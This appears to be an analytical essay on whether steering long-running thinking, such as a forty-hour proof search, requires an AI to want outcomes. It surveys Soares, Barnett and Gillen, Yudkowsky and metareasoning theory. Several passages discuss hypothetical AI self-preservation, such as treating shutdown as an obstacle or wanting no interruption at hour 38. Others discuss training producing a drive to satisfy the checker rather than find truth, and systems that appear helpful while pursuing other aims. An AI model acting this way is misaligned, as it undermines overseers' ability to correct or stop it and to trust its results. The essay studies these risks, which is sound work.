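# Does directing one's own long-running thinking require wanting outcomes?

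## What does it mean for a thinker to want a result?

Long-running cognition is thinking that takes many steps that build on one another, as in a research project or a long proof search. Cognitive control means steering that thinking by choosing what to attend to, what to ask next, how much effort to spend, and when to check, switch or stop. People make these choices constantly, and AI systems now make many of them too, in runs that last hours or days.

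Some argue, mostly in discussions of AI safety, that only a mind that aims at results can direct its own long-running thinking well. If so, anyone who builds a strong problem-solver also builds something that wants outcomes, at least within its own thinking. How much this matters depends on what "want" means and what the mind wants.

### A proof search with forty hours

Suppose a system has 40 hours to prove or disprove a conjecture, a mathematical statement whose truth nobody has yet established. The system could be a person, a program or a team of either. It can take three routes. On the direct route, it builds a proof from smaller results, called lemmas. On the counterexample route, it runs computer searches for a case where the statement is false. On the translation route, it restates the problem in another branch of mathematics, where known theorems might apply.

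Real proof searches already look much like this. Shurui Liu, a Stanford mathematician who helps build AI systems for research, describes several in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Pharos, a group of cooperating AI programs, found a new proof of a result in algebraic geometry in 19 hours and 57 minutes, with no human intervention. It tried seven routes, split them into 30 sub-routes and established 273 intermediate facts, of which the final proof uses four. An older system, Danus, spent about 50 active hours on a problem in combinatorics and established 3,157 facts, of which the main theorem needed 499. These are the builders' accounts of selected successes, so they are weak evidence of how often such runs fail. But they make forty hours a realistic figure, and they suggest how much of the work lies in choosing what to pursue.

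The system in the example faces at least these control choices:

- **Where to attend.** Three routes, each with a dozen half-finished lemmas, compete for the next hour.
- **What to ask next.** The next question may be a special case, a lemma, or a changed version of the conjecture itself. Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, built a proof-writing system around the observation that research on a conjecture may require revising the statement along the way.
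- **How long to persist.** The direct route has stalled for five hours. It may be one idea short of a proof, or it may be hopeless.
- **When to check.** Checking a lemma takes time, but a false lemma wastes everything that rests on it.
- **When to stop.** The system may stop with a proof, with a disproof, with a request for help, or with the admission that the question remains open.

Psychologists study the same choices in people under the name "metareasoning". Richardson and Ball (2024), in *Progressing the Development of a Collaborative Metareasoning Framework*, separate monitoring, which tracks how well the thinking is going, from control, which acts on that information. A confident reasoner tends to carry on, while one with low confidence may change strategy, ask for help or give up. Ball and Richardson (2025) point out in *Metareasoning* that control also has to end the work once the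 outcome is good enough. According to *The intersection between Descriptivism and Meliorism in reasoning research*, this framework assumes that people are generally motivated to give right answers. Since that motivation is itself a want, the framework does not settle whether control needs wanting.

### Models, rewards and scaffolds

Much of the debate concerns AI systems, so some machine learning terms are needed. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. The chain of thought is the working a model writes before its answer. In the forty-hour search, control choices may therefore appear there as ordinary sentences, such as a note to drop the direct route and test small cases.

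Reinforcement learning trains a model by making rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward is a number, for example 1 if an automatic checker accepts the finished proof and 0 if it does not. Reward changes the model during training, but a model that later works on a new conjecture need not receive any reward or represent it internally.

A reward of this kind arrives only at the end, which gives little guidance at hour 12. Liu lists this sparseness among the things that separate research from competition problems: it is hard to tell whether a partial result means anything. A value function is one remedy. It estimates how much total reward will follow from a given state or choice. With a reward of 1 or 0, the value of a state is simply the probability of eventual success. If every further hour also costs 0.01, the value of pursuing a route becomes

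V = p − 0.01 × h,

where p is the chance that the route succeeds and h is the number of hours it should take. Take some invented figures. The direct route has a 30% chance and needs 10 hours, so its value is 0.20. The counterexample search has only a 25% chance but needs 2 hours, so its value is 0.23, and it should go first.

A scaffold is the software or people outside a model that split work, store notes, check results and tell the model what to do next. Engineers often call the software part a "harness", and Liu gives their usual definition of an agent as a model plus a harness. The model sees only the text that the harness gives it. Scaffolds can take over a good deal of cognitive control. In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures by Encoding How Theorems Build* (2026), for example, an AI reviewer of conjectures is instructed to choose whether to proceed, revise, stop or declare itself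 unable to judge. It has a budget in dollars and steps, and it gets a message to finish when it has used 85% of that budget. In Danus, one program plans routes and assigns work but does no mathematics, and another decides whether each claimed fact is correct.

A system's evaluator is the part that scores options, and it may be in the model, the scaffold or a person. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) describes a system from other researchers in which separate language models rank unfinished proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The rankings influence which proof the system develops next. The builders needed this substitute because an unfinished proof has no objective score.

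### Behaviour, drives and feelings

A system wants an outcome in the behavioural sense if it brings about that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever happens inside it. This definition comes from Nate Soares's 2023 post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. One could test the proof search by deleting the notes on the direct route, slipping in a false lemma or taking away the algebra software. If the search still settles the conjecture, the system wants the conjecture settled in this sense, and the case is stronger if the search survives more kinds of interference.

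Philosophers have a similar idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. Critics object that the simplest version implies that people who stutter desire to stutter. The behavioural sense seems to avoid this objection, since people who stutter do not look for another way to stutter when something prevents them.

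It has a different weakness, which is that the same behaviour may fit several wants. A search that aims at the truth about the conjecture and one that aims at getting past the checker will look the same until the checker makes a mistake, and Danus's checker did occasionally accept false claims. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by watching behaviour or by probing a model's internal states. Even if that is so, one can still tell whether a search recovers from setbacks, which is most of what the argument about long-running cognition requires. The ambiguity matters more for safety. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with the wrong objectives may still look helpful, because looking helpful serves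 those objectives.

An outcome-seeking drive is an internal state or process that favours thoughts or actions because of the result they are expected to bring. One example would be an evaluator inside the system that ranks the three routes by their chance of settling the conjecture. A forecast alone is not a drive. Philosophers commonly say that beliefs aim to fit the world, whereas desires aim to make the world fit them. PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* sets out this contrast. In these terms, an estimate that the translation route has a 20% chance of success is like a belief. It becomes part of a drive when the system gives that route more or less time because of it.

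A drive can be as simple as a written goal. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses simulated characters that run on language models and keep goals in memory, such as planning a Valentine's Day party. The software uses those goals to decide whether a character should attend to something new, which is cognitive control by means of a stored sentence. Whether that sentence counts as a desire depends on one's theory of desire. On the functional account in Pettit's *Desire* (1998), a state counts as a desire because of the role it plays alongside belief in producing action, and no particular feeling is necessary.

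A thinker can want a result in the behavioural sense but not the internal one, or the reverse. If a conjecture has a proof, a program that lists every possible proof in order of length and checks each in turn will eventually find it, and no dead end will stop the search. So with unlimited time the program wants a proof in the behavioural sense, although nothing in it ranks one idea above another. With 40 hours it would make almost no progress. Conversely, a system could want a result in the internal sense, ranking every option by predicted result, but predict so badly that it never settles anything.

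Felt desire consists of feelings such as an urge, pleasure at the thought of success and frustration when a proof stalls. Some philosophers take these feelings to be the essence of desire. In *Desire*, Schroeder (2006) lists that view beside two rivals, one based on action and one on reward-based learning. The argument about long-running cognition needs only the behavioural sense of desire or an outcome-seeking drive. Its premises concern which thoughts get chosen, and a system that felt nothing could satisfy them all. Someone who reserves "desire" for conscious beings can replace "wants" with "steers toward" without changing the reasoning.

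### How far the want reaches

Wants also differ in how far their objects extend beyond the thinking. In the forty-hour example, the narrowest want is to know whether the conjecture holds, which is a result in the system's own thinking. A want for a completed task extends a little further, such as wanting a written proof or disproof that the checker accepts by hour 40. This is a task-scoped goal, meaning one limited to a single assignment, with an end point and bounded means, such as a fixed budget and one computer. A want can also be for a lasting state of the world, which has no end point, such as mathematicians continuing to accept the result or the project that produced it keeping its funding.

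These wants may produce identical behaviour for most of the run. Suppose the counterexample search succeeds at hour 31. A system that wanted only to know has what it wanted. A system with a task-scoped goal writes up the disproof, submits it and stops. A system that wanted lasting acceptance still has reasons to act, for instance to answer critics or promote the result.

However, wanting a result within one's own thinking can lead to wanting things outside it. Philosophers call a desire intrinsic when its object matters for its own sake and instrumental when the object matters as a means. The system's desire for a particular lemma is instrumental, because it wants the lemma only to complete the direct route. In the same way, a system that wants only to know whether the conjecture holds could come to want things outside its thinking, such as more computing time or no interruption at hour 38.

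### The argument

The case for the claim that strong long-running cognition requires wanting runs as follows.

1. Long problems throw up obstacles that nobody foresaw at the start.
2. Something must therefore choose, again and again, among the possible next thoughts.
3. Choices that reliably lead to success must respond to how much each option is expected to contribute to the result.
4. Responding in that way is a kind of wanting.

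So whatever reliably solves long problems wants results, at least within its own thinking.

Premise 1 is well supported for research, though not for every long task. Liu notes that a research problem has no fixed set of moves and may have no solution, and that a technique that solved one problem often fails on the next. A long multiplication also has many dependent steps, but a fixed procedure covers all of them.

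The word "something" in Premise 2 is deliberately broad, because the chooser might be the model, its scaffold, a supervisor or a fixed timetable. If the chooser is outside the model, the whole arrangement may want the result while the model on its own does not.

The argument depends mainly on premise 3. Suppose that only the translation route can work and that it needs 20 hours. A timetable that splits the 40 hours equally gives each route 13 hours and 20 minutes, so it always fails. A system that spends 4 hours on each route and then commits to the most promising one finishes after 28 hours, provided that 4 hours are enough to identify the right route. Here the system succeeds because it responds to the result. But the example does not show that the system must look ahead, because a simple rule such as "continue wherever the last hour produced a verified lemma" might pick the same route.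 The example also does not help where nobody can state the result in advance. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) sketches an AI that would go on making mathematical discoveries indefinitely, and notes that the right objective for such a system is unknown. The argument is strongest for problems like the forty-hour one, where everyone can agree on what would count as success.

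Premise 4 is close to true by definition if "wanting" is meant in the behavioural sense, which describes a system that keeps finding its way to a result despite obstacles. If the premise is about outcome-seeking drives, it is a stronger claim and needs evidence about what goes on inside the system. The argument becomes misleading if someone defends the premise in the behavioural sense and then draws conclusions about drives.

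Premises 1 to 4 do not establish that such a system will also want things in the world. To establish that, one would have to add that the system takes account of events outside the proof, that it can influence them, and that no other aim or limit holds it back. A system working on the conjecture might have no representation of the operator who can switch it off at hour 38, or it might have one and still treat the operator's decision as final.

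## Why might long research need a mind that aims at results?

The third of the four premises needs the most defence. It is that choices that reliably lead to success must respond to how much each option will contribute to the result. Nate Soares defended it in November 2023 in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. He was answering people who had noticed that language models showed few signs of wanting anything, and who asked when the researchers who had predicted goal-driven AI would change their minds. Soares replied that the same models also did badly at long tasks, such as novel engineering projects or writing a series of books full of foreshadowing, and he thought this was nearly the same fact as their showing few signs of wanting anything.

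Soares argues that plans keep going wrong in ways the planner did not foresee. A system that moves to a new target after each surprise will not reach its original one. So a system that does reach distant targets must keep turning back toward them, and that is wanting in the behavioural sense. On a small scale, a strong chess program wins however its opponent plays, so it steers the board toward checkmate as if checkmate were its goal. Soares thinks chess and engineering differ only in degree.

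He calls the point vague and almost tautological, and offers no experiment. His definition of wanting and his description of long tasks both include reaching a target despite obstacles, so the conclusion follows almost from the wording alone and gives no information about drives.

Soares also claims, with what he says is even less argument, that the target a system pursues may not be the one its training rewarded. Evolution favoured humans who passed on their genes, but people came to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. Those wants helped our ancestors pass on their genes, and the difference became obvious when people invented birth control. If training in the proof search rewarded proofs that the checker accepted, the system might come to pursue true theorems, the checker's acceptance, or long chains of verified lemmas, since any of these would usually have earned the reward.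 If Soares is right, we can't infer what a strong researcher wants from the fact that it wants something.

Soares infers that a system very good at removing obstacles would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. In a review below Soares's post, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, lists three ways to avoid this. The system might also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to put integrity first when the two wants conflict. It might want its goal in a way that never makes betrayal look attractive. Or people might decline to build systems that pursue long-term goals without a person in the loop. Byrnes thinks the post is obvious and not crisp, but he does not deny that long tasks and wanting go together.

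### Tasks that nobody can write a recipe for

Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, argue for premise 3 in more detail. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They had in mind research on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and they begin with how people specify such work. You can give a cook exact instructions for a cake, or ask for a cake and leave the steps to the cook. Nobody can write exact instructions for curing cancer, so we can only describe the outcome, such as a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed.

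They define a goal about outcomes with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another:

MI(a; g | s) ≤ ε

Here a is what the system did early on, s is the later state of the world, g is whether it achieved the goal, and ε is a small number. Once you know how things turned out, you learn almost nothing more about whether the system succeeded by finding out what it did along the way. The forty-hour search fits this definition because the checker reads only the finished text, so a correct proof counts equally whether it came from the direct route or the translation route. A constraint instead depends on what the system did. For example, you can't tell from the finished proof whether the system kept to one computer during the forty hours. Barnett and Gillen expect powerful systems to have both goals about outcomes and constraints, but they think the goals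 contribute most to solving problems.

Their reason is that hard research keeps producing obstacles that are new and unlike one another. A system could in principle prepare a response to everything that might go wrong, but it would need an enormous number of responses. Suppose the proof search checks its progress every two hours, and each check has three possible results. Over 40 hours that makes 3²⁰ possible histories, or about 3.5 billion. A system that waits to see what happens needs only 20 responses. Prepared responses also fail when nobody imagined that kind of obstacle. A system that stores a description of the outcome can study the obstacle and look for another way to reach that outcome.

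Barnett and Gillen argue that a system need only be good enough at pursuing outcomes to do hard research, as people are, even though people often give up. They compare this to a walking robot that recovers from a gentle poke but not from being knocked over. They also accept that an AI can write fairly simple code, and be worth using, without these abilities.

A mathematician who is stuck may try small cases, drop an assumption or look for a similar theorem. These habits help with obstacles nobody foresaw, and someone could follow them without having the outcome in mind at each step. So even if responses prepared in advance fail, that does not by itself prove that a system must store the outcome and work toward it. The best reply from those who think it must is that something has to pick the right habit and notice when it has failed.

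### The thinking loop at hour 12

The process that directs long-running thinking is often described as a loop with three parts. A proposer suggests what to do, a model predicts what would happen, and a critic scores how good that would be. If the score is low, the proposer tries again.

A puzzle shows why the loop is useful. Someone hands you a sheet of paper and scissors and asks you to cut a hole you can climb through. If you have never seen the puzzle, you probably have no habit that produces the answer. But you can imagine a cut, realize the hole would be too small, and imagine another. Habits still matter because they suggest which cuts to imagine, and the loop lets you test those suggestions before you cut the paper.

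At hour 12 of the proof search, the direct route is stuck on a lemma. As before, value is the chance of success minus 0.01 for each hour. All the figures are invented.

1. The proposer suggests attacking the same lemma again. The model gives this a 10% chance of leading to a full proof in 4 hours, so the critic scores it 0.06.
2. The proposer suggests a weaker lemma. The model gives a 60% chance that it is provable and a 40% chance that the rest of the proof would then still work. Together that is 24%. At 5 hours the score is 0.19.
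3. The proposer adds an assumption that the direct route satisfies anyway. The new lemma is provable with a 50% chance, and the rest then works with a 70% chance, which makes 35%. At 6 hours the score is 0.29.

The system starts on the third option. At hour 15 it finds the new lemma is false. The model lowers its forecast, and the loop runs again, perhaps sending the search to the counterexample route. The system's behavior looks like the turning back toward the target that Soares describes. Its internal process also fits the definition of an outcome-seeking drive, because the system picks thoughts for the results it expects from them.

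What the system wants depends mainly on its critic. If the same proposer and model were paired with a critic that counts verified lemmas per hour, the system would abandon the hard lemma and prove easy facts until time ran out. This is one way Soares's second claim could come true, since training might produce a critic that tracks something other than the trainers' aim. Knowledge elsewhere in the system would not necessarily correct the critic, just as a person who has never taken heroin may know that it brings intense pleasure and still feel no pull toward it.

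Some programs have parts much like these. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, combines a network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning with a search that uses the rules of the game to look ahead. Language models usually have no separate critic, and may propose, predict and judge in successive sentences of one chain of thought.

A stronger version of the argument is that any system capable of research beyond human ability must work in roughly this way. It must have some model of why a move leads to a result, and choose the move for that reason. Premise 4 would then be true of drives as well as of behaviour. The thinking loop is evidence that such a design works, but showing that no other design would work takes a further argument. How far ahead a good chooser must look is partly a mathematical question.

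### Choices inside a computation

Control also involves much smaller choices than which lemma to try. The essayist Gwern discusses them in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a reply to the idea that AI could be safe if it only answered questions and left the acting to people. Such an AI would be a tool, like a map program that suggests a route for you to drive, whereas an agent carries out the action it has chosen. Gwern argues that agents will be better even at answering questions, because answering well involves actions such as choosing which parts of the input to study, when to consult an outside memory and how much computing to spend.

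Much of the support comes from statistics. Researchers who check data as it arrives can often stop an experiment after a fraction of the planned sample. A design that puts more effort where the uncertainty is greatest can gain 50% or more over one that splits effort evenly. These results apply directly to the timetable that gave each route 13 hours and 20 minutes, and they support one part of premise 3, that good choices respond to something learned along the way.

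One of Gwern's examples suggests that the chooser doesn't have to be very sophisticated. If people join the shorter of two randomly chosen queues instead of joining one at random, the longest wait falls sharply, but comparing three or more queues helps much less. A proof search might likewise get most of the benefit from a crude comparison between two routes.

Not every internal choice looks like wanting, either. Gwern counts attention, which gives some parts of a neural network's input more weight than others, as an internal choice. Attention does amount to a choice about what to process, and training shaped it to give better answers, but a network can weight its input usefully without representing the better answer as something to bring about. If attention were enough for wanting, ordinary language models would all want things, and we would learn very little from premise 4 about what distinguishes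 a long-running researcher.

Gwern also gives a short proof that agents perform at least as well as tools. An agent can always refrain from acting, so it can do whatever a tool does, and it can also act when that helps. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to act. It shows only that agency doesn't hurt performance, so a tool could still be good enough for the conjecture.

### Is proving theorems a special case?

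Mathematics is where one might most expect thinking without wants. In a September 2021 discussion, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, said he expected that a system could learn to prove theorems far beyond human level without having goals about the real world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that Ngo was underestimating how much different skills have in common. He argued that people prove theorems with abilities that evolved for chipping stone axes and dealing with other people, so an AI that learned mathematics as deeply might be close to being able to do those other things too. He compared this to a system trained to drive red cars well, which would also be able to drive blue ones.

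He also said that "Human math is very much about goals", since people want to prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. This supports the view that long research involves wanting results within one's own thinking. Extending that view to wanting things in the world depends on the claim about shared skills, and Yudkowsky admitted he had not found a good way to explain why he believed that claim.

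He conceded that a system might prove one theorem slightly beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture, by memorising a great many shallow patterns and searching very deeply. He was not sure this would work, but his view did not rule it out. Such a system would need an outer framework, like AlphaZero's search, to direct the work. That framework might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself, so he thought it plausible that a superhuman prover of formal theorems that was not an agent would be much easier to build.

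Systems like Danus, in which a planning program assigns work but does no mathematics, have since taken a similar form. They still need to steer toward a result, but much of the steering happens in a separate part whose aims people can read and change.

Science looked harder than mathematics to Yudkowsky for three reasons. People have to understand and judge the answer, whereas a machine can check a formal proof. The system has to form hypotheses about the real world. It may also have to design experiments, which means searching for actions whose consequences will distinguish between hypotheses. He thought that analysing data the system had not helped collect would be more dangerous than mathematics but perhaps less so than active science.

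Ngo noted that when he writes a poem, he may plan only a few words ahead, yet the whole poem ends up highly polished. Yudkowsky answered that planning is only one way to succeed at search. A cat, for instance, catches mice largely through responses learned from past successes and failures, and need not search through possible futures each time. On this account, a system's history can lead it to aim at a result in the behavioural sense, with little or no forecasting in the moment. This broadens what counts as aiming, but it also weakens the claim that a capable system must contain a thinking loop.

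Ngo's other case was a planner that works only on hypothetical situations, writing plans to get from an imagined state to a goal. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and that such a system might be somewhat safer. But he said the planner would become dangerous if given a description of the actual world, even with no internal change. He thought the danger lay in the structure of planning, regardless of who or what carries out the plan.

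### Answering a question about X without wanting X

Critics of Soares's post draw the opposite lesson from such planners. They argue that a system may be very good at working out which action would do most to bring about X without wanting X. If it gives equally good advice when asked about Y, it has a general skill at linking actions to consequences, and the person asking supplies the target. Language models already adapt to obstacles in this sense, because they suggest a way around a setback if you describe one.

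According to this objection to premise 4, long tasks need choices that respond to results, but making such choices is not the kind of wanting that should worry anyone. The worry depends on a target that people cannot see or change. If people can change the target by editing a sentence in the instructions, then "want" means different things in the premise and the warning.

Defenders answer that a system with an adjustable target still has a target. They would first establish that long tasks need wanting, then ask separately whether people can read and control the wants. This seems right as a matter of definition, since the proof search steers toward whatever conjecture the user names and so has a want, in the behavioural sense, for as long as the run lasts. But this defence makes the case somewhat less alarming, because steering toward one named conjecture on Monday and a different one on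 Tuesday doesn't show that a system has any lasting aim of its own.

A standard reply about planning is that nobody can write out a whole research plan beforehand, just as nobody can write out a winning list of chess moves before the opponent has played. Something has to keep reasoning as events unfold, and on this view that continuing reasoner is what people should worry about. Critics respond that one could ask a question-answering system afresh after each event. The run as a whole would then be directed at the result, while the system might aim only to give a good answer each time. Soares's post does not rule this out, and whether it works well enough is largely an empirical question.

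Critics also doubt that the length of a task is what matters. They think it more likely that training on reward across many situations produces systems that want reward, or something that goes with it, and that this tendency grows with general competence. They therefore object to the link between premise 1 and premise 3, since a very able system might acquire wants from training on short tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares have since taken a position that fits this view fairly well. The page *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, links drive to training for effectiveness in general. The critics also asked Soares to name a task that AI could not do before it began to want things. Any answer could be tested only by observing running systems.

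### Planning, design and pure thought

Another objection is that Soares's argument may hold for planning but not for design. Someone who runs a factory must respond to late deliveries and broken machines, whereas a rocket designer may start from a full specification and produce a drawing. A large enough neural network might produce that drawing in a single pass, as a language model often answers a question. Human engineers would then build a prototype, find what the specification had left out and ask the network again, so people, rather than the network, would keep returning to the target.

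This is an objection to premises 1 and 2. If no surprises come up during the work, nothing has to choose repeatedly among possible next thoughts. The usual answer is that designers run into surprises while thinking. They sketch an engine, see that it would overheat and change it, which has the same structure as dealing with a late delivery.

For a proof, that answer is persuasive. Nothing outside the forty-hour search changes, including whether the conjecture is true. But the system does not know the consequences of what it already believes, and it cannot predict the order in which it will discover them. The false lemma at hour 15 is as much of a surprise as a broken machine would be. Barnett and Gillen's list of hard tasks accordingly includes Fermat's Last Theorem, which involves no suppliers or laboratory equipment.

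Some of the other reasons to expect a system to want outcomes in the world don't apply to pure thought. A proof search can get past its obstacles without modelling the people around it. But when research includes experiments, the obstacles may be people and equipment, and a system that cannot reason about them will do worse.

A larger network may solve in a single pass what a smaller one could solve only after an hour of trial and error. As models improve, they will produce more proofs this way, and the argument that long research requires wanting outcomes won't apply to those proofs, because it assumes a long series of attempts. The argument will still apply to problems that take the stronger system many hours of attempts, and open research will probably continue to include such problems.

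## What does the theory of choosing what to think about prove?

Premise 3 is that good choices must respond to expected results. Rational metareasoning, a branch of decision theory, makes a similar claim precise enough to prove things about it. It concerns how an ideal thinker would direct its thinking if thinking takes time and time has value, whereas psychologists who study metareasoning ask how people direct theirs.

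*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to two 1968 papers, one by J. E. Matheson and one by I. J. Good, who wanted a better way to control search in chess. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed it into a general theory, notably in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). In their theory, a thinker first chooses which computations to run and then chooses an action in the world, such as which proof route to commit to. A computation is any step of thinking that might change the thinker's estimate of its options, such as trying a small case or checking a lemma.

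### What a thought is worth

In its simplest form, the definition is:

value of a computation = expected value of the best choice after it − value of the best choice now − its cost

Suppose option A is worth 50 for certain, while option B is worth 100 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. B is worth 40 on average, so a thinker who had to choose now would take A. A computation would reveal whether B is worth 100 or nothing, but running it would reduce the final payoff by 5. The thinker would then take B if it is worth 100 and A otherwise, for an average of 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70 before subtracting the 5. The value of the computation is 70 − 50 − 5 = 15, so the thinker should run it.

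The 15 comes entirely from the chance that the thinker changes its mind. If the good version of B were worth only 45, the thinker would take A whatever the result, and the value of the computation would be 50 − 50 − 5 = −5. The best option to think about need not be the one that currently looks best. In the original example, the thinker gains by examining B even though it rates B below A. Likewise, in the forty-hour proof search, an hour looking for a flaw in the favourite route can be worth more than an hour refining it.

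Hay and colleagues use the same point against a popular family of search methods that choose what to simulate next using formulas designed for gamblers at slot machines. A gambler loses money by trying a bad machine, but simulating a bad move usually takes the same amount of computation as simulating a good one, so the formulas steer a program away from low-rated moves more than they should. They also contain no rule for when to stop thinking and act.

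Now suppose the thinker does not care how things turn out, so that A, the good B and the bad B are all worth 50 to it. No computation can improve on 50, so the value of checking B is −5 and the thinker stops at once. Hay and colleagues prove more generally that an ideal thinker runs, on average, at most as many computations as the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. The value of perfect information is what the thinker would gain by learning the true worth of every option at no cost, which is 70 − 50 = 20 in the first example. The limit there is 4 computations at a cost of 5 each, or 40 at a cost of 0.5. For a thinker with no preference between outcomes, the limit is zero, however small the cost of a computation.

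This theorem is probably the closest the theory comes to proving that thinking requires wanting, but it covers only ideal thinkers. A program following a fixed timetable can keep a proof search going for forty hours without preferring anything, though it may use the hours badly. The values in the formula are also just numbers that somebody has to supply, so the theorem applies equally to a system that cares about the outcome in some rich sense and to a program whose author typed in 50 and 100.

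### When one step of foresight is too little

The definition above assumes that the thinker runs one computation and then chooses, but research rarely works that way. Suppose A is again worth 50, and B is a proof route that is worth 100 if two lemmas both hold and nothing otherwise. Each lemma has a 50% chance of holding, so B is worth 25 on average, and checking one lemma subtracts 2 from the payoff. If the first lemma holds, B rises to 50, which only equals A, so one check cannot improve the choice. The check therefore has a value of −2, and the thinker stops.

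That is a mistake. Half the time the first lemma fails, and the thinker takes A. The other half, it checks the second lemma, and its best choice is then worth 75 on average. After subtracting 2 for each check, the plan is worth 59.5 on average, 9.5 more than taking A straight away.

Hay and colleagues prove that whenever this one-step rule favors another computation, the ideal thinker also continues. The rule can stop too early, however, because changing one's mind often takes several computations. Stopping is sure to be right if the rule would also stop in every situation that further thinking could lead to. The example does not meet this condition, because once the first lemma holds, the second check has a one-step value of 75 − 50 − 2 = 23, so the rule would continue.

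*Learning to select computations* (2017) corrects this fault with a full definition, in which the value of a computation is the improvement it brings if the thinker then continues in the best possible way, minus the loss from that whole course of thinking. By this definition, the first check is worth 9.5. The same paper describes thinking as a chain of decisions in which each computation brings a small loss and only the final choice brings a gain. A thinker choosing by immediate reward alone would therefore never think, since stopping gives a reward of 50 at once and a computation brings only a loss. In this framework, the gain that justifies a step of thinking always comes after that step.

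An ideal thinker may even put more computation into a decision than the decision is worth. Hay and colleagues give a case where one option has a known success rate of one half, and the other succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time. If the penalty for each simulation is small enough, the ideal thinker keeps simulating the second option until successes outnumber failures by two, or the reverse. Mixed results can prolong this to any length, though long runs are exponentially unlikely. Stopping because it has already computed too much would be an error, since that computation can't be recovered. Likewise, how long the proof search should persist with a stalled route depends on what another hour might reveal.

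A thinker also cannot choose optimally by giving each line of thought a permanent score. Suppose a long shot is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, and a steadier option is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, with even odds in both cases. Finding out what either one is worth subtracts 0.2 from the final value. If these are the only options, the thinker should look into the long shot first. If there is also a third option with a sure value of 1, the thinker should look into the steadier one first, although nothing about the first two options has changed. Hay and colleagues use this case to show that the usual method for slot-machine problems, which scores each option separately, cannot be optimal here.

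Simple rules nevertheless perform well in practice. Russell and Wefald (1989) concluded in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* that the single-step assumption was untenable in general, but their program for the board game Othello soundly beat a standard search that evaluated positions the same way, and it examined significantly fewer of them. Hay and colleagues tested several rules on a choice among 25 options with unknown success rates. The one-step rule soon stalled because no single simulation could change which option was in the lead. A rule that could consider many further simulations, but of only one option at a time, beat all the others. They also changed how a strong Go program chose its simulations. On a small 9 × 9 board, with 10,000 simulations per move, the changed version won 64% of games against the original.

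### Deciding how to decide

Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation, and it takes effort. Suppose checking B is worth 15. If the effort of finding that out subtracts 3, the thinker still gains 12. If it subtracts 20, the thinker would have done better to check B without estimating anything, or to take A without checking. To know which case it is in, the thinker would need to estimate the value of estimating, which also takes effort, and so on without end.

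Even without the regress, the calculation is usually impractical, and choosing what to think about can be harder than solving the original problem. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes finding the best sequence of computations as intractable, and *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) says the same of calculating the value of computation in general.

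In practice the regress ends because, at some level, the thinker follows a rule without calculating whether the rule is worth following. The rule may be an approximation that takes little compute, such as the one-step rule, or a constant that somebody tuned. In the Go experiments, the modified program stopped simulating when the estimated value of one more simulation fell below a millionth, a threshold that Hay and colleagues chose by having the programs play each other at various settings. The rule may also be learned, as in *Learning to select computations*, so that the heavy computation happens before the thinking starts. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same framework to language models, where the computations are stretches of reasoning.

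So the top level of the process is something like a habit. It works because a designer, a training process or evolution fitted it to results, as with Yudkowsky's mouse-catching cat. This counts against the strongest version of the argument, since some of a capable researcher's control over their thinking must work without predicting where each move leads. But a defender can accept this and say that the habit only starts and stops a process that does compare results, and the regress gives no reason to doubt that.

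These theorems also address problems unlike long research. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, all the work its authors knew of either dealt with choices among separate options or treated connected problems as if they were separate. In a game, the value of a move depends on how well one plays afterwards, so it changes as one thinks. A proof search has the same structure over a much longer period. The theory is thus best developed for short deliberations over a fixed list of options, which are nearly the opposite of long-running thinking.

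### A proof that choosing step by step can fail

A more recent group of proofs concerns the longer case directly. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model reasoning one step at a time acts as a step-wise greedy policy, meaning it always takes the step that looks best now. The paper compares this policy with two alternatives. Beam search keeps several partial paths alive and ranks them by the scores of their steps so far. Lookahead simulates what would follow from each candidate step before choosing one.

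They prove three propositions, all for worlds where each action has a single known effect:

1. **Step-wise choice can be arbitrarily bad.** Take any scoring rule that prefers step *a* to step *b*. One can build a world in which *a* leads nowhere and *b* leads to a reward as large as one likes.
2. **A wider search does not cure this.** If beam search keeps eight paths, build a world with nine decoy steps that score 1 and a good step that scores 0. The search discards the good step immediately and cannot get it back.
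3. **Even the shortest lookahead can cure it.** In the first kind of world, a chooser that simulates what follows each step sees the reward after *b* and takes it.

The third proposition depends on a loose definition of one-step lookahead. Its proof counts two rewards, one for the step itself and one for the next step. Under the definition in the paper's appendix, one-step lookahead would count only the first and would fail in this world. The appendix also shows that any fixed amount of lookahead can be too little. In a 40-step task, a chooser that counts the next 3 rewards can miss 9 rewards of the largest possible size if each lies just beyond the rewards it counts.

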